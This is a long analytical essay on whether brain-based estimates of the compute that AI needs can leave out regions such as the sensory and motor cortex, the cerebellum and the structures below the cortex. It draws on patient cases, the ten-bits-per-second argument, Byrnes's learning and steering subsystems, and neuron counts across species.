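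Some people with hydrocephalus lose a lot of the white matter beneath the cortex. White matter contains almost no neurons or synapses, so neither way of counting the brain's compute includes it. Losing these connections can hurt a person's thinking without changing the estimate.

Babies with hydranencephaly, by contrast, lack most or all of their cerebral hemispheres. The essay describes two, both profoundly disabled. One turned his head towards sounds and music, and the other had no definite awareness of his surroundings. Few such children live more than a few years.

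### What a missing region proves

When someone does a task without a region, what remains of the brain must be enough for it:

compute needed for the task, at the level reached ≤ compute the remaining tissue uses

The right-hand side is an upper limit because the remaining tissue may also be doing many other things. It applies to a brain that has reorganised over years, so it can differ from the compute the same tissue would use in a healthy person.

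Suppose someone halves Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s to 5e14 because people with one hemisphere can talk, reason and finish school. The new figure still leaves several things unproved:

- **The size of the cut.** If compute follows neuron count, losing half the cortex removes only 9% of the total, which leaves about 9e14. The reduction approaches half only if nearly all the compute is at cortical synapses, or if half the cerebellum stops contributing as well.
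- **How hard the remaining half works.** Its neurons might fire more often than usual or form extra connections, and would then use more than their normal share.
- **Performance at a professional level.** The highest score in the table, 118, is just short of the 90th percentile, and most of the others are far below it.
- **Other tasks.** A test that takes an afternoon says little about whether someone could review a difficult paper over a week.
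- **Speed.** If the patients think more slowly than other people, matching a typical person's pace could take more than 5e14.
- **Learning.** Five of the six patients had both hemispheres until they were at least 4, although one was diseased. Engineers can often remove much of a trained artificial network with little loss, but a network that starts out at the smaller size usually learns less well. People born without a cerebellum are better evidence here, since they never had one to learn with.
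- **The minimum.** Even if 5e14 is enough, less might be too.

It is also a mistake to subtract every region that some patient manages without. Some people manage without a left hemisphere and others without a right one, but children with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of both, are severely disabled. Each hemisphere can partly stand in for the other, so evidence that people can manage without either one doesn't show that they can manage without both. Similarly, the accountant's case and the six hemispherectomy patients don't justify subtracting the cerebellum and half the cortex together, because a person without a cerebellum may rely on both hemispheres to compensate.

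Choosing only patients who do well gives a misleading picture of the usual outcome, but it matters less for an upper limit on compute. One person who does a task well without a region shows that the task can be done without it. Even if a hundred others do it badly, that would not show the region is necessary, because seizures, missed schooling or damage elsewhere could be responsible. We would therefore learn more about the compute needed from a full set of cognitive tests on someone like the accountant than from the average IQ of a much larger group.

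## How much of the cortex serves the senses and movement, and can it be left out?

An estimate for an AI that only thinks might also leave out part of the cortex, because a system that reads and writes text may not need the areas that serve the senses and movement. On a generous count, these areas cover nearly half of the human cortex, so leaving them all out would roughly halve the cortex's compute. Doing so is justified only if they contribute little to thinking.

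### Where sensory cortex ends

Most sensory areas contain maps. Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and similar pitches activate neighbouring points in the auditory cortex. The motor cortex contains a rough map of the body.

Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, used these maps to divide the cortex. Volunteers lay in a scanner and watched a wedge rotate around a screen, listened to sounds that swept up or down in pitch, or moved one body part after another between face and foot. A patch of cortex counted as a map if it responded in time with the cycle and different points within it peaked at different moments. They then drew the borders by hand on an average brain, guided by earlier studies.

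They marked out 117 areas in each hemisphere: 57 visual, 34 auditory, 20 for bodily sensation and 6 for movement. Together these cover 47% of the neocortex. The number of areas is a poor measure of how much cortex each sense takes up, partly because auditory areas tend to be smaller. *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems of the human and macaque brains* cites an earlier estimate by Orban and colleagues that vision takes up 20% to 30% of the human cortex. That would leave 17% to 27% for hearing, bodily sensation and movement together, if both estimates use the same boundary for the visual cortex.

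The other 53% is roughly the association cortex, although we know only that the scans showed no simple map there. Some maps may be too small for the scanner to detect. It measured activity in blocks about 3 mm wide, and in owl monkeys a map of a quarter of the visual field can be little more than 1 mm across.

For a compute estimate, though, I'm more worried that 47% is too high. The "visual" areas include parts of the prefrontal cortex, which textbooks associate with planning, and the "auditory" areas include part of area 45, which belongs to a region important for language. Although these areas respond to the position of a wedge or the pitch of a sound, someone building a system to reason and write would have little reason to leave them out.

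### Monkeys and mice

Researchers can draw borders more directly in animals. According to the review *Cortical plasticity within and across lifetimes*, they usually record from hundreds of points in the cortex while presenting sights, sounds and touches, then stain the tissue to see where the cells or their wiring change.

*Establishing neuroanatomical correspondences across mouse and marmoset brain structures* compares two standard brain atlases, and gives these shares of the cortex by volume:

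| Part of the cortex | Mouse | Marmoset (a small monkey) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Bodily sensation | 27.0% | 6.1% |
| Motor | 19.8% | 5.7% |
| Parietal association | 2% | 7.1% |
| Temporal association | 2.5% | 14% |

Even with hearing left out, the first three rows add up to 58% of the mouse's cortex and 50% of the marmoset's. The human figure of 47% isn't much lower, though the methods differ too much for a close comparison. In macaques, vision alone takes up about 50% of the cortex.

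The primary visual cortex, or V1, differs more clearly between species. *Cortical adaptation of the night monkey to a nocturnal niche environment* reports that it covers 20.4% of the cortical surface in marmosets and 11.7% in macaques. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes human V1 as 10,000 modules of about 0.5 mm² each, which works out to roughly 50 cm², or 2.5% of a typical neocortex of 2,038 cm². Human V1 would then be about twice the size of a macaque's, while the whole human cortex is about ten times as large, so most of the extra human cortex lies outside V1.

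### What would be left

The simplest way to turn these shares into compute is to assume that every square centimetre of cortex needs the same amount:

compute left in the cortex = cortex total × (1 − share of area removed)

If every neuron needs 13 operations per millisecond, the cortex needs about 2e14 FLOP/s. Removing every area with a sensory or motor map leaves 1.1e14. Removing only the visual areas leaves 1.4e14 to 1.6e14.

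The effect on a whole-brain estimate depends on how much of the total was in the cortex to begin with:

| Areas removed | Reduction if every neuron needs the same compute | Reduction if nearly all the compute is in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, low estimate (20% of cortex) | 4% | 20% |
| Vision, high estimate (30%) | 6% | 30% |
| Every area with a sensory or motor map (47%) | 9% | 47% |

Starting from 1e15 FLOP/s, these cuts leave between 5.3e14 and 9.6e14 FLOP/s. The reduction is small when every neuron counts equally, because most neurons are in the cerebellum. But anyone leaving out the motor cortex would presumably also leave out the parts of the cerebellum that serve movement. If those parts make up half of the cerebellum, the total falls by about half even when every neuron counts equally.

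Equal compute per area is only an approximation. Zheng and Meister give each V1 module about 100,000 neurons, which makes a billion in all. V1 would then have about 6% of the cortex's neurons on 2.5% of its surface. If neuron density is even across the rest of the cortex, correcting for this raises the removed share only from 47% to 49%. Counting synapses instead could lower the share slightly. If synapses are about equally dense everywhere, volume is a better guide to their number than surface area. V1 is thinner than the average cortex in all three monkeys in the night monkey study, so it has a smaller share of the volume than of the surface. In macaques it has 10.3% of the volume.

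A bigger problem is that nobody has good average firing rates for each area of the human cortex, and the number of spikes through synapses depends directly on those rates. If neurons in the sensory areas, the 47% of the cortex with maps, fired twice as often as those elsewhere, they would account for 64% of the cortex's spikes through synapses.

### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister compare how much information the senses take in with how much a person uses, and their argument seems relevant to how that compute is divided.

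A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to pick one of about a thousand possibilities. An expert typist copying English text manages about 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

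How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that the result means the typist is choosing among roughly 1,000 strings of letters they could produce in the next second.

Other activities give similar rates. A deck of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so a champion who memorised the order of a deck in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits a second. Someone who inspects a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has taken in 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. The highest rates in the survey are between 30 and 50 bits a second, for recognising objects.

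The senses take in far more than the roughly 10 bits a second that a person's behaviour expresses. A single colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this down to a billion and divide it by the 10 bits a second of behaviour to get a ratio of 1e8, which they call the "sifting number". A single cortical neuron, at about 2 bits per spike and a few spikes a second, can transmit roughly as much information as a person's behaviour does.

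They suggest that the brain works in two modes. An "outer brain" close to the senses and muscles handles huge amounts of information in parallel. An "inner brain" combines the few bits that matter with memories and goals, and decides what to do. They can see why the outer brain needs so many neurons, since V1 has to process every part of the image at once, but they are puzzled that the inner brain has so many too. The prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as V1, enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains, yet people seem to follow only one train of thought at a time. By comparison, a realistic model of simple decisions needs just 2,000 neurons, and AlexNet, an early neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses 650,000.

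Zheng and Meister suggest that the inner brain's neurons may be busy switching between the many small tasks that make up ordinary behaviour (making tea involves 45 of them). They don't conclude that most of these neurons are surplus, or that thinking needs very little compute. They also suspect that experiments with very simple tasks have missed most of what the prefrontal cortex does. The comparison models also do much less than a person. A circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce a monkey's simple perceptual choices, but that is a far simpler task than reviewing a scientific paper.

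#### How much computation can ten bits hide?

The output rate measures how many possibilities someone chooses between, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the work behind the choice. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, whether the move took a second or an hour of thought. The satisfiability problem is a more extreme case, because its answer is a single yes or no, however long the search takes.

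Language models can also differ greatly in compute while producing output at the same rate. Running one usually takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number, like a synaptic weight) for each token, a piece of text about four characters long. At one bit per character, 10 bits a second is about 2.5 tokens a second. To write at that speed, a model with a billion parameters would need 5e9 FLOP/s. A model with a trillion would need 5e12 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much, if it used all of them for every token.

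A high input rate doesn't prove that the computation is heavy. A security camera that only checks whether the picture has changed takes in millions of bits a second but does very simple arithmetic on them. The outer brain probably does use a lot of compute, but the main evidence for this is its large number of neurons and synapses. Its input rate of a billion bits a second adds little to that evidence.

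#### Replies to the ten-bit figure

The main objection is that the ten-bit figure excludes most of what the body does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious control of standing and walking. According to Case Western's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines new study* (2025), he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes could reveal much higher rates.

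In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. His article appears on the website of Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an interest in showing that people could use a faster connection. If his estimate is right, the sifting number falls from 1e8 to about 2e6, which is still very large.

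Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure but interprets it as measuring only high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn requires the fingers to find their grip, the muscles to work together and the sense of touch to correct small errors. This control is fast and complicated, but it adds nothing to the total because it serves a choice that has already been counted. Jiang thinks much of it happens in the spinal cord, the cerebellum and the body itself.

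An older study, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, reports a similar contrast. It estimates the capacity of cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own thoughts and actions, at 3 to 4 bits a second, and cites about 4.3 million bits a second for the visual system.

These replies mostly concern movement, so they matter little for an AI that never moves. If anything, they support leaving out the motor areas, because they suggest that much neural processing goes into carrying out decisions that take few bits to specify. They don't show how much processing it takes to reach a good decision.

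### Thinking without sight or movement

One argument for leaving these areas out is that a person reading a page has to turn patterns of light into letters before thinking about what they mean, whereas a text-based AI gets the letters directly. The AI also doesn't need to move a hand to write its answer. The eye outputs up to 100 million bits a second, whereas Zheng and Meister's figure for reading is 28 to 45 bits a second. A system that starts from text skips nearly all of the processing between these two stages.

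Someone or something still has to do much of that work. When a text-based system reads a description of an accident, it relies on what a witness saw. An AI that has to inspect the scene itself would need its own vision, and some definitions of human-level AI include tasks like that.

The abilities of people who cannot see or move also seem to support the case. People born blind become lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, may never walk but usually have normal intelligence. Stephen Hawking did much of his physics while almost completely paralysed, although he had learned to walk, write and do mathematics before he became ill.

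But these people don't show that humans can think with half a cortex, because most of them still have the brain tissue. In most people born blind, the damage is in the eyes or the optic nerves, and the visual cortex is still there. Paralysis often comes from damage to the spinal cord, nerves or muscles. In those cases the motor cortex can keep working, which is why brain implants can help some paralysed people communicate. Zheng and Meister describe an implant that reads signals from the motor cortex as a person imagines writing by hand, and types 90 characters a minute.

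People who have lost the tissue itself are better evidence. The hemispherectomy patients had lost one hemisphere, including its visual and motor areas, and the six whom Kliemann and colleagues scanned had normal verbal scores. But they still had a full set of sensory and motor areas on the other side. Adults who lose all of V1 to a stroke become blind but can still hold a conversation and reason about what they hear. V1 is only about 2.5% of the cortex, so their cases support a much smaller cut than 47%.

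### The visual cortex of people born blind

In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to language and arithmetic. Marina Bedny and colleagues scanned blind volunteers as they listened to speech, and found that parts of the visual cortex responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. Her lab later found that parts of the visual cortex also became more active as arithmetic problems got harder. The same areas did not respond this way in sighted people, even when blindfolded.

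Other researchers have used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex briefly, which caused blind people to make more mistakes when reading Braille or thinking of a verb to go with a noun. Sighted people given the same pulses had no such trouble with comparable tasks. These results are stronger evidence than activity alone that the tissue is doing something useful, and they suggest that the visual cortex helps process language in people born blind.

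A blind mathematician's ability doesn't show that the 70% to 80% of the cortex outside the visual areas is enough for mathematics, because she may be using most of her cortex, including the visual areas, to do it. This removes the most obvious argument for subtracting those areas from a compute estimate.

It doesn't show that mathematics needs the visual cortex, either, because sighted mathematicians do equally good work while their visual cortex is mainly used for seeing. Most likely, cortex that gets no signals from the eyes takes on whatever work reaches it through its other connections. Some studies find that people born blind remember spoken material better than sighted people do, so the extra tissue may help a little without being necessary.

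These findings also give some support to the assumption of equal compute per area. If the same piece of cortex can process either images or sentences, its circuitry is probably fairly general, so there is less reason to think that a square centimetre of visual cortex does a very different amount of computation from one of association cortex. But a brain that develops without sight may wire and use its visual cortex differently from a sighted brain.

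### Do sensory areas take part in thought?

Sighted people may still use their visual cortex to think. When asked how many windows their house has, people often picture the house and count. Many brain-scanning studies, though not all, have found that picturing something activates visual areas, sometimes including V1. Sensory areas would then be helping to solve the problem even with the eyes closed.

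People with aphantasia cannot form mental images, but they can usually still say how many windows their house has, and some have successful careers in science or design. Imagery therefore seems to be one of several ways to solve such problems. An AI could use another, but that would also need compute, and nobody knows whether it would need less.

Sereno and colleagues object to the common assumption that areas with maps can't support higher-level thought. They offer a testable speculation that patterns of activity could leave the mapped areas, combine as they travel across the rest of the cortex, and return to a mapped area to produce speech or movement. If something like this is true, the maps would be part of how people understand a sentence or a scene, and the line between the 47% and the 53% would not separate sensing from thinking.

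Perception may be necessary for learning concepts, even if a person can do without it later. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by lifting things. An AI might similarly need sensory processing during training but little afterwards. That would lower the compute needed to run the system, but not to train it.

People born blind show that no single sense is essential. They use words like "glance" and "stare" correctly and know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and they must have learned much of this from what other people say. But they can still hear and touch, and no human case shows what someone would learn with no senses at all. Language models trained only on text are better evidence, because they learned a great deal about objects, places and colours without perceiving any. However, they learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people with working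 senses wrote it. Leaving out perception therefore seems possible, but it may take more training data and compute to learn the same concepts.

### Moravec's observation

Hans Moravec, who made some of the early forecasts based on the brain, wrote in a 1988 book that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. In his view, abstract reasoning only seems difficult because it is recent and people aren't yet very good at it.

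If perception and movement are the harder part, an AI without them might save much more than the 47% estimated from cortical area. The brain might also reason inefficiently, in which case a machine could do the work of the remaining 53% with far less compute than the brain uses.

Moravec's own view of reasoning, however, suggests a reason to count the sensory and motor areas. He thought reasoning works only because a much older and more powerful store of sensory and motor knowledge supports it. Without that support, a system might reason badly or have to get the same knowledge elsewhere, as language models do from text.

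His observation was also about how hard these skills were to program, which is different from how much compute they take. Programmers in 1988 could write the rules of draughts but didn't know how to write rules for recognising a cup. Once networks could learn from examples, recognising objects in photographs turned out to need rather little compute. AlexNet takes roughly 1e9 operations to classify a picture, while a language model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2e11 to produce one token. Moving a body through a cluttered kitchen has stayed difficult for longer, but that may be because robots have had much less data to learn from.

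## Is the neocortex enough by itself?

Another way to shrink a brain-based estimate is to keep the whole neocortex and drop everything else. The reasoning is that the cortex does the thinking, while the older structures beneath it mostly run the body. Jeff Hawkins and Ray Kurzweil have both written popular books that defend a version of this view. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins describes the cortex as about 150,000 similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil divides it into about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each, some of which recognise the strokes of a letter and others whole words. (That would take 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the usual count for the cortex.)

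Both think that the cortex repeats one basic circuit and gets nearly all its knowledge from learning. They can think this without believing that a cortex alone would behave like a person, and Hawkins says that its model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". The view combines two claims, that intelligence is located in the cortex and that a compute estimate can ignore the rest of the brain. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the cortex could well do most of the thinking and still be useless without other parts.

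### One circuit, many times over

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area of the neocortex processes its inputs in much the same way. On his account, an area handles vision or hearing because of what it connects to, not because it has special circuitry.

Experiments on ferrets support him. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see, though less sharply than normal. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to speech, which also supports him.

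Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, adds an argument from anatomy in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). Most of the human cortex has six layers, but older parts such as the hippocampus have about three, and anatomists find a fairly continuous series of forms in between. If three-layer and six-layer cortex ran unrelated algorithms, the intermediate forms should not work, just as a program halfway between a list-sorter and a logic-solver would do nothing useful. A single learning algorithm with adjustable settings could work in all of these forms.

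Cortical areas also differ in thickness and in how they develop, as a commenter on Byrnes's post who was familiar with the neuroscience pointed out. The motor cortex largely lacks the fourth layer, which receives most signals from the thalamus in other areas. Byrnes treats such differences as settings of a common algorithm, and quotes Hawkins as saying that Mountcastle never ruled out variation. Allowing for this variation makes the hypothesis more believable but harder to test, because almost any difference could count as a setting.

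Some of the evidence against uniformity is weaker than it looks. Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience*, a post on a software company's blog, cites 50 types of interneuron in the visual area V1 as evidence of the variety of brain cells. But the only work on interneuron diversity in its reference list is about the spinal cord, where "V1" names a class of cells.

When researchers compare enough species, they find that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varies, contrary to an older claim that it is about the same everywhere. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give averages of about 11,000 for an African elephant, 80,000 for humans and 123,000 for squirrel monkeys. The same algorithm could still run in all three, but a compute estimate can't treat a square millimetre of cortex as a fixed unit across species.

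Even if the neocortex were perfectly uniform, that would not show that it is enough by itself. Uniformity would mean that someone who understood one area was close to understanding the others. The cerebellum's circuit is even more uniform, and nobody takes that as proof that the cerebellum could produce thought by itself.

### What fails when the other parts are damaged

Patients give the clearest evidence that the cortex depends on structures outside it. Four groups of structures matter most here.

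The thalamus passes on signals from the senses and also exchanges signals with nearly every area of the cortex. A stroke that damages the middle of the thalamus on both sides can cause coma or extreme sleepiness, and survivors often have severe problems with memory and motivation. Karen Ann Quinlan stopped breathing in 1975 and lived for ten more years without regaining awareness. Pathologists who examined her brain found the worst damage in the thalamus, while much of the cortex had survived.

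The basal ganglia may help the brain carry out one action while blocking others. Their output cells normally inhibit parts of the thalamus. The cortex sends signals to the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia. When the striatum quiets some of the output cells, the matching part of the thalamus is free to excite the cortex. After damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, some patients sit for hours without doing anything and say that their minds are empty. They may still respond normally if someone asks them a question or sets them a problem, and some have normal IQ scores. They would do much better in an exam than in a job where they had to decide what to do next.

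**The hippocampus.** In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides, along with some neighbouring tissue. Molaison, then 27, could still hold a conversation, and his IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he forgot new events within minutes. Damage in childhood can do less harm. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early hippocampal damage who could not reliably remember what had happened that day. All three still went to mainstream schools, learned to read and gained roughly normal factual knowledge. But each had kept part of the hippocampus, so their cases don't show that a person could learn as much without one.

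A small stroke in the upper brainstem can leave a person in a coma with an undamaged cortex, because cells there keep the cortex awake. In humans, only about 70,000 cells in the hypothalamus make a chemical called orexin, and people who lose around 90% of them develop narcolepsy and fall asleep suddenly during the day. The hypothalamus and brainstem also produce hunger, thirst and much of the brain's reward signalling, without which an animal has little reason to do one thing rather than another.

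These cases show that the cortex can't work by itself in a human. An AI needs some way to choose its next step and, in longer tasks, to remember earlier steps, but it doesn't need tissue to keep it awake.

### Essential parts that hardly change the total

According to Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, the parts of the human brain outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum have only about 0.7 billion neurons between them. At 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, they would need

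13 × 1,000 × 7e8 ≈ 9e12 FLOP/s

which is under 1% of the whole-brain total and would add about 4% to the cortex's 2e14. The hippocampus is already in the cortical count, and is small too. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite about 250 million neurons for the human hippocampus and amygdala (a nearby structure involved in fear and other emotions) together, or 0.3% of the brain's neurons.

Counting synapses probably gives a similar answer. If each of the 0.7 billion neurons had 7,000 synapses, the average for the neocortex, they would add 5e12 synapses to the 1.4e14 there, or under 4%. But nobody has a good synapse count for these structures, and their energy use suggests that they might do more computation than their cell numbers imply. Rough figures put their share of the brain's energy use at 36%, against 51% for the cerebral cortex. If compute were proportional to energy use, including them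 would raise a cortex-only estimate by 70%, which is still less than a doubling.

The orexin cells show that a region's share of the compute is a poor measure of its importance. At the same 13 operations per millisecond per cell, all 70,000 of them would need about 1e9 FLOP/s, roughly 1/200,000 of the figure for the cortex, but losing most of them can make it unsafe for someone to drive.

Leaving these structures out of a cortex-based estimate gains little. Including them adds a few per cent on most counts and avoids the objection that the remaining system could never wake up or get started. Galois is probably right that human intelligence comes from the whole brain working together, although its post gives no data for this. Apart from the cerebellum, this is a fairly minor objection to a cortex-only compute estimate, though it would be a strong objection to a cortex-only theory of intelligence.

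### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes instead divides the brain by which parts "learn from scratch", meaning that their output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning during its life. An artificial network with random starting weights does this, and so does a blank memory stick. Genes can still specify the learning rules, how the areas connect and how quickly each area learns, as long as they don't supply the learned content.

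He puts three structures in this group, and defines each of them broadly:

- the cortex, including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala;
- the striatum and closely related tissue;
- the cerebellum.

Together they make up what he calls the Learning Subsystem. He estimates that the cortex and striatum take up about 80% of the brain's volume, the cerebellum about 10%, and the whole group more than 90%. His figure for the group was 96% until July 2024, when he removed the thalamus, which he thinks does other jobs as well as helping the cortex learn, and the pallidum, which contains the output side of the basal ganglia.

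The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In a companion post, *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes describes it as a store of inborn rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold. It also trains the Learning Subsystem with rewards and error signals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward gaining status, so similar learning algorithms learn very different skills.

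This explains why the brain processes vision in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means a bird. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genes don't determine which of its neurons will come to represent such a shape, so they can't wire those neurons to the escape response. They can instead wire the response to a simpler detector in the brainstem.

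Byrnes also argues from the granule cells. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them by his figure, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. With four inputs per cell, and about 30 nearby fibres to choose from for each input, listing the connections would take

5e10 cells × 4 inputs × 5 bits = 1e12 bits ≈ 125 gigabytes

Genes could still specify a regular pattern with a short rule. But if the fine wiring is random, as he thinks, whatever receives signals from the granule cells has to learn what those signals mean.

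Evidence from newborns is mixed. Byrnes cites researchers who claim that the cortex has no control over eye, face and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year. But his commenter pointed out that animals raised with their eyelids closed already have cells in the visual cortex tuned to lines at particular angles. Waves of spontaneous activity in the retina could have trained those cells before the eyes opened, so their tuning doesn't refute the theory. The answer matters mostly for training compute, because if evolution has put useful content into the cortex, an AI that starts from random weights has more to learn than a baby does.

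*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by another researcher interested in how the brain trains itself, calls the two-part picture a remarkable synthesis. Byrnes says few neuroscientists have considered the question. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the mind has many inborn specialised parts, would probably disagree with Byrnes's answer.

Byrnes considers both subsystems essential, and objects that Hawkins plans to copy the cortex while saying little about what will steer it. But the steering part of an AI could be very different from a human's. Byrnes expects it to need something like curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and speech, though it may need these only early in training. He doubts that it needs hunger, fear of spiders or human social instincts, and points out that some people who lack the usual social instincts are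 very good at science and planning.

An AI's equivalent of the Steering Subsystem would probably need little compute. The Steering Subsystem has under 1% of the brain's neurons, so even a complete copy would add little to most estimates. Some of its tasks, such as detecting whether a sound is human speech, are easy for existing software. The cerebellum would add much more, because it has most of the Learning Subsystem's neurons. Byrnes thinks an AI could do without it, because people born without one can live independently and hold down jobs. Some can, but doctors have tested few of them well enough to show how much their abilities are impaired.

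### Elephants, whales and bears

Comparing species is another way to find out which part of the brain intelligence depends on. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which is roughly the cortex and striatum together, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. This order seems to match the animals' intelligence, but a share can be high because the rest of the brain is small, and it doesn't measure how much brain tissue an animal has.

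Neuron counts are a better guide to compute. Before counting the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability goes with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure, the elephant in Herculano-Houzel and colleagues' study should be far ahead of any human, because it had three times as many neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. Its cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. The researchers concluded that cortical neurons are the better match for cognition. Their figures for other species fit this fairly well:

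| Animal | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 billion (estimated) |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion (estimated) |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Macaques and baboon | 1 to 3 billion |

Elephants do seem to fall around this point in the ranking. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* says they have good long-term memory but are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror.

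The elephant is good evidence against measuring intelligence by total neuron count, but weaker evidence that the cerebellum doesn't matter for thought. The researchers suspect that many of the extra cells in its cerebellum control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction. If so, the elephant could have an ordinary number of cerebellar cells for other purposes.

The elephant's low number of cortical neurons also isn't enough to tell us how much computing its cortex does. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that these neurons are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals, counting all their branches. If each had three times as many synapses as a human cortical neuron, the two cortices would have about the same total, and an estimate based on synapses would no longer put humans ahead. The researchers leave open how many synapses these neurons have.

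Whales are harder to reconcile with the idea that cortical neuron counts track intelligence. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. They extrapolated from small samples, so the total could be wrong, but it would have to be more than double the true figure for pilot whales to have fewer than humans. Pilot whales show no sign of reasoning better than people, although it is hard to design a fair test for an animal that lives at sea and has no hands. If the count is right, having more cortical neurons isn't enough to produce human-level ability, and how they connect or what they learn must matter too.

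### The cerebellum keeps pace with the cortex

In most mammals, species with more neurons in the cortex also have more in the cerebellum, and the two numbers rise together at a nearly constant rate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds about 4.1 more cerebellar neurons for each additional cortical neuron across several groups of mammals. Humans fit this pattern. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that most mammals have 12% to 25% of their neurons in the cortex.

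There are exceptions. The table shows ratios for the elephant and for the carnivores in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*:

| Animal | Cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron |
|---|---|
| African elephant | 44.8 |
| Brown bear | 36.9 |
| Lion | 7.4 |
| Hyena | 6.7 |
| Human | 4.2 |
| Cat, raccoon | 3.8 |
| Dog | 3.2 |
| Banded mongoose | 2.7 |

As brains evolved, they usually gained four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, which suggests that the cortex and cerebellum work as a pair. Every neuron uses energy, so adding that many to the cerebellum would be odd if the cortex could grow more capable by itself. This is a reason to be wary of leaving the cerebellum out of a compute estimate. But the ratio could also come from how the two structures develop in the embryo, or from larger brains needing more of both for unrelated reasons.

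It also makes comparisons between species less useful than they seem. When two quantities rise together, any measure of intelligence that tracks one will also track the other. Only species that break the pattern can separate them, so most of the evidence favouring cortical neurons comes from a few unusual animals. The brown bear has a high ratio because it has unusually few cortical neurons, so it would be a good test case if anyone had carefully compared bears with other carnivores on difficult problems.

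Evidence from apes suggests that the cerebellum matters too. In 2014 Robert Barton and Chris Venditti reported that the cerebellum grew faster during ape evolution than expected from the growth of the neocortex, so apes, including humans, have larger cerebellums relative to their neocortex than monkeys do. They suggested that this growth supported technical skills such as making tools. They compared volumes rather than neuron counts, which may be why the human ratio of cerebellar to neocortical neurons looks ordinary.

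*Asymmetric scaling of cerebellar cortex and deep nuclei reshapes input-output architecture* (Saleem, Avram and colleagues, 2026) compares a marmoset, a macaque and a human. In that order, the cerebellum's folded outer layer grew much more than the clusters of cells that carry its output. More tissue therefore processes information for each output cell, which might mean that more computation goes into each signal. The preprint includes no apes other than humans, so it can't show when the change happened, nor does it show that the extra tissue serves reasoning. Apes also climb, swing and handle objects precisely, and any of these could have favoured a larger cerebellum.

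### Parrots and crows

Birds have no neocortex, yet some solve problems about as well as monkeys or apes. Crows make tools and seem to plan ahead, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens performed much like apes across a range of tests. Birds instead have a different kind of pallium, the outer part of the forebrain from which the mammalian cortex also develops.

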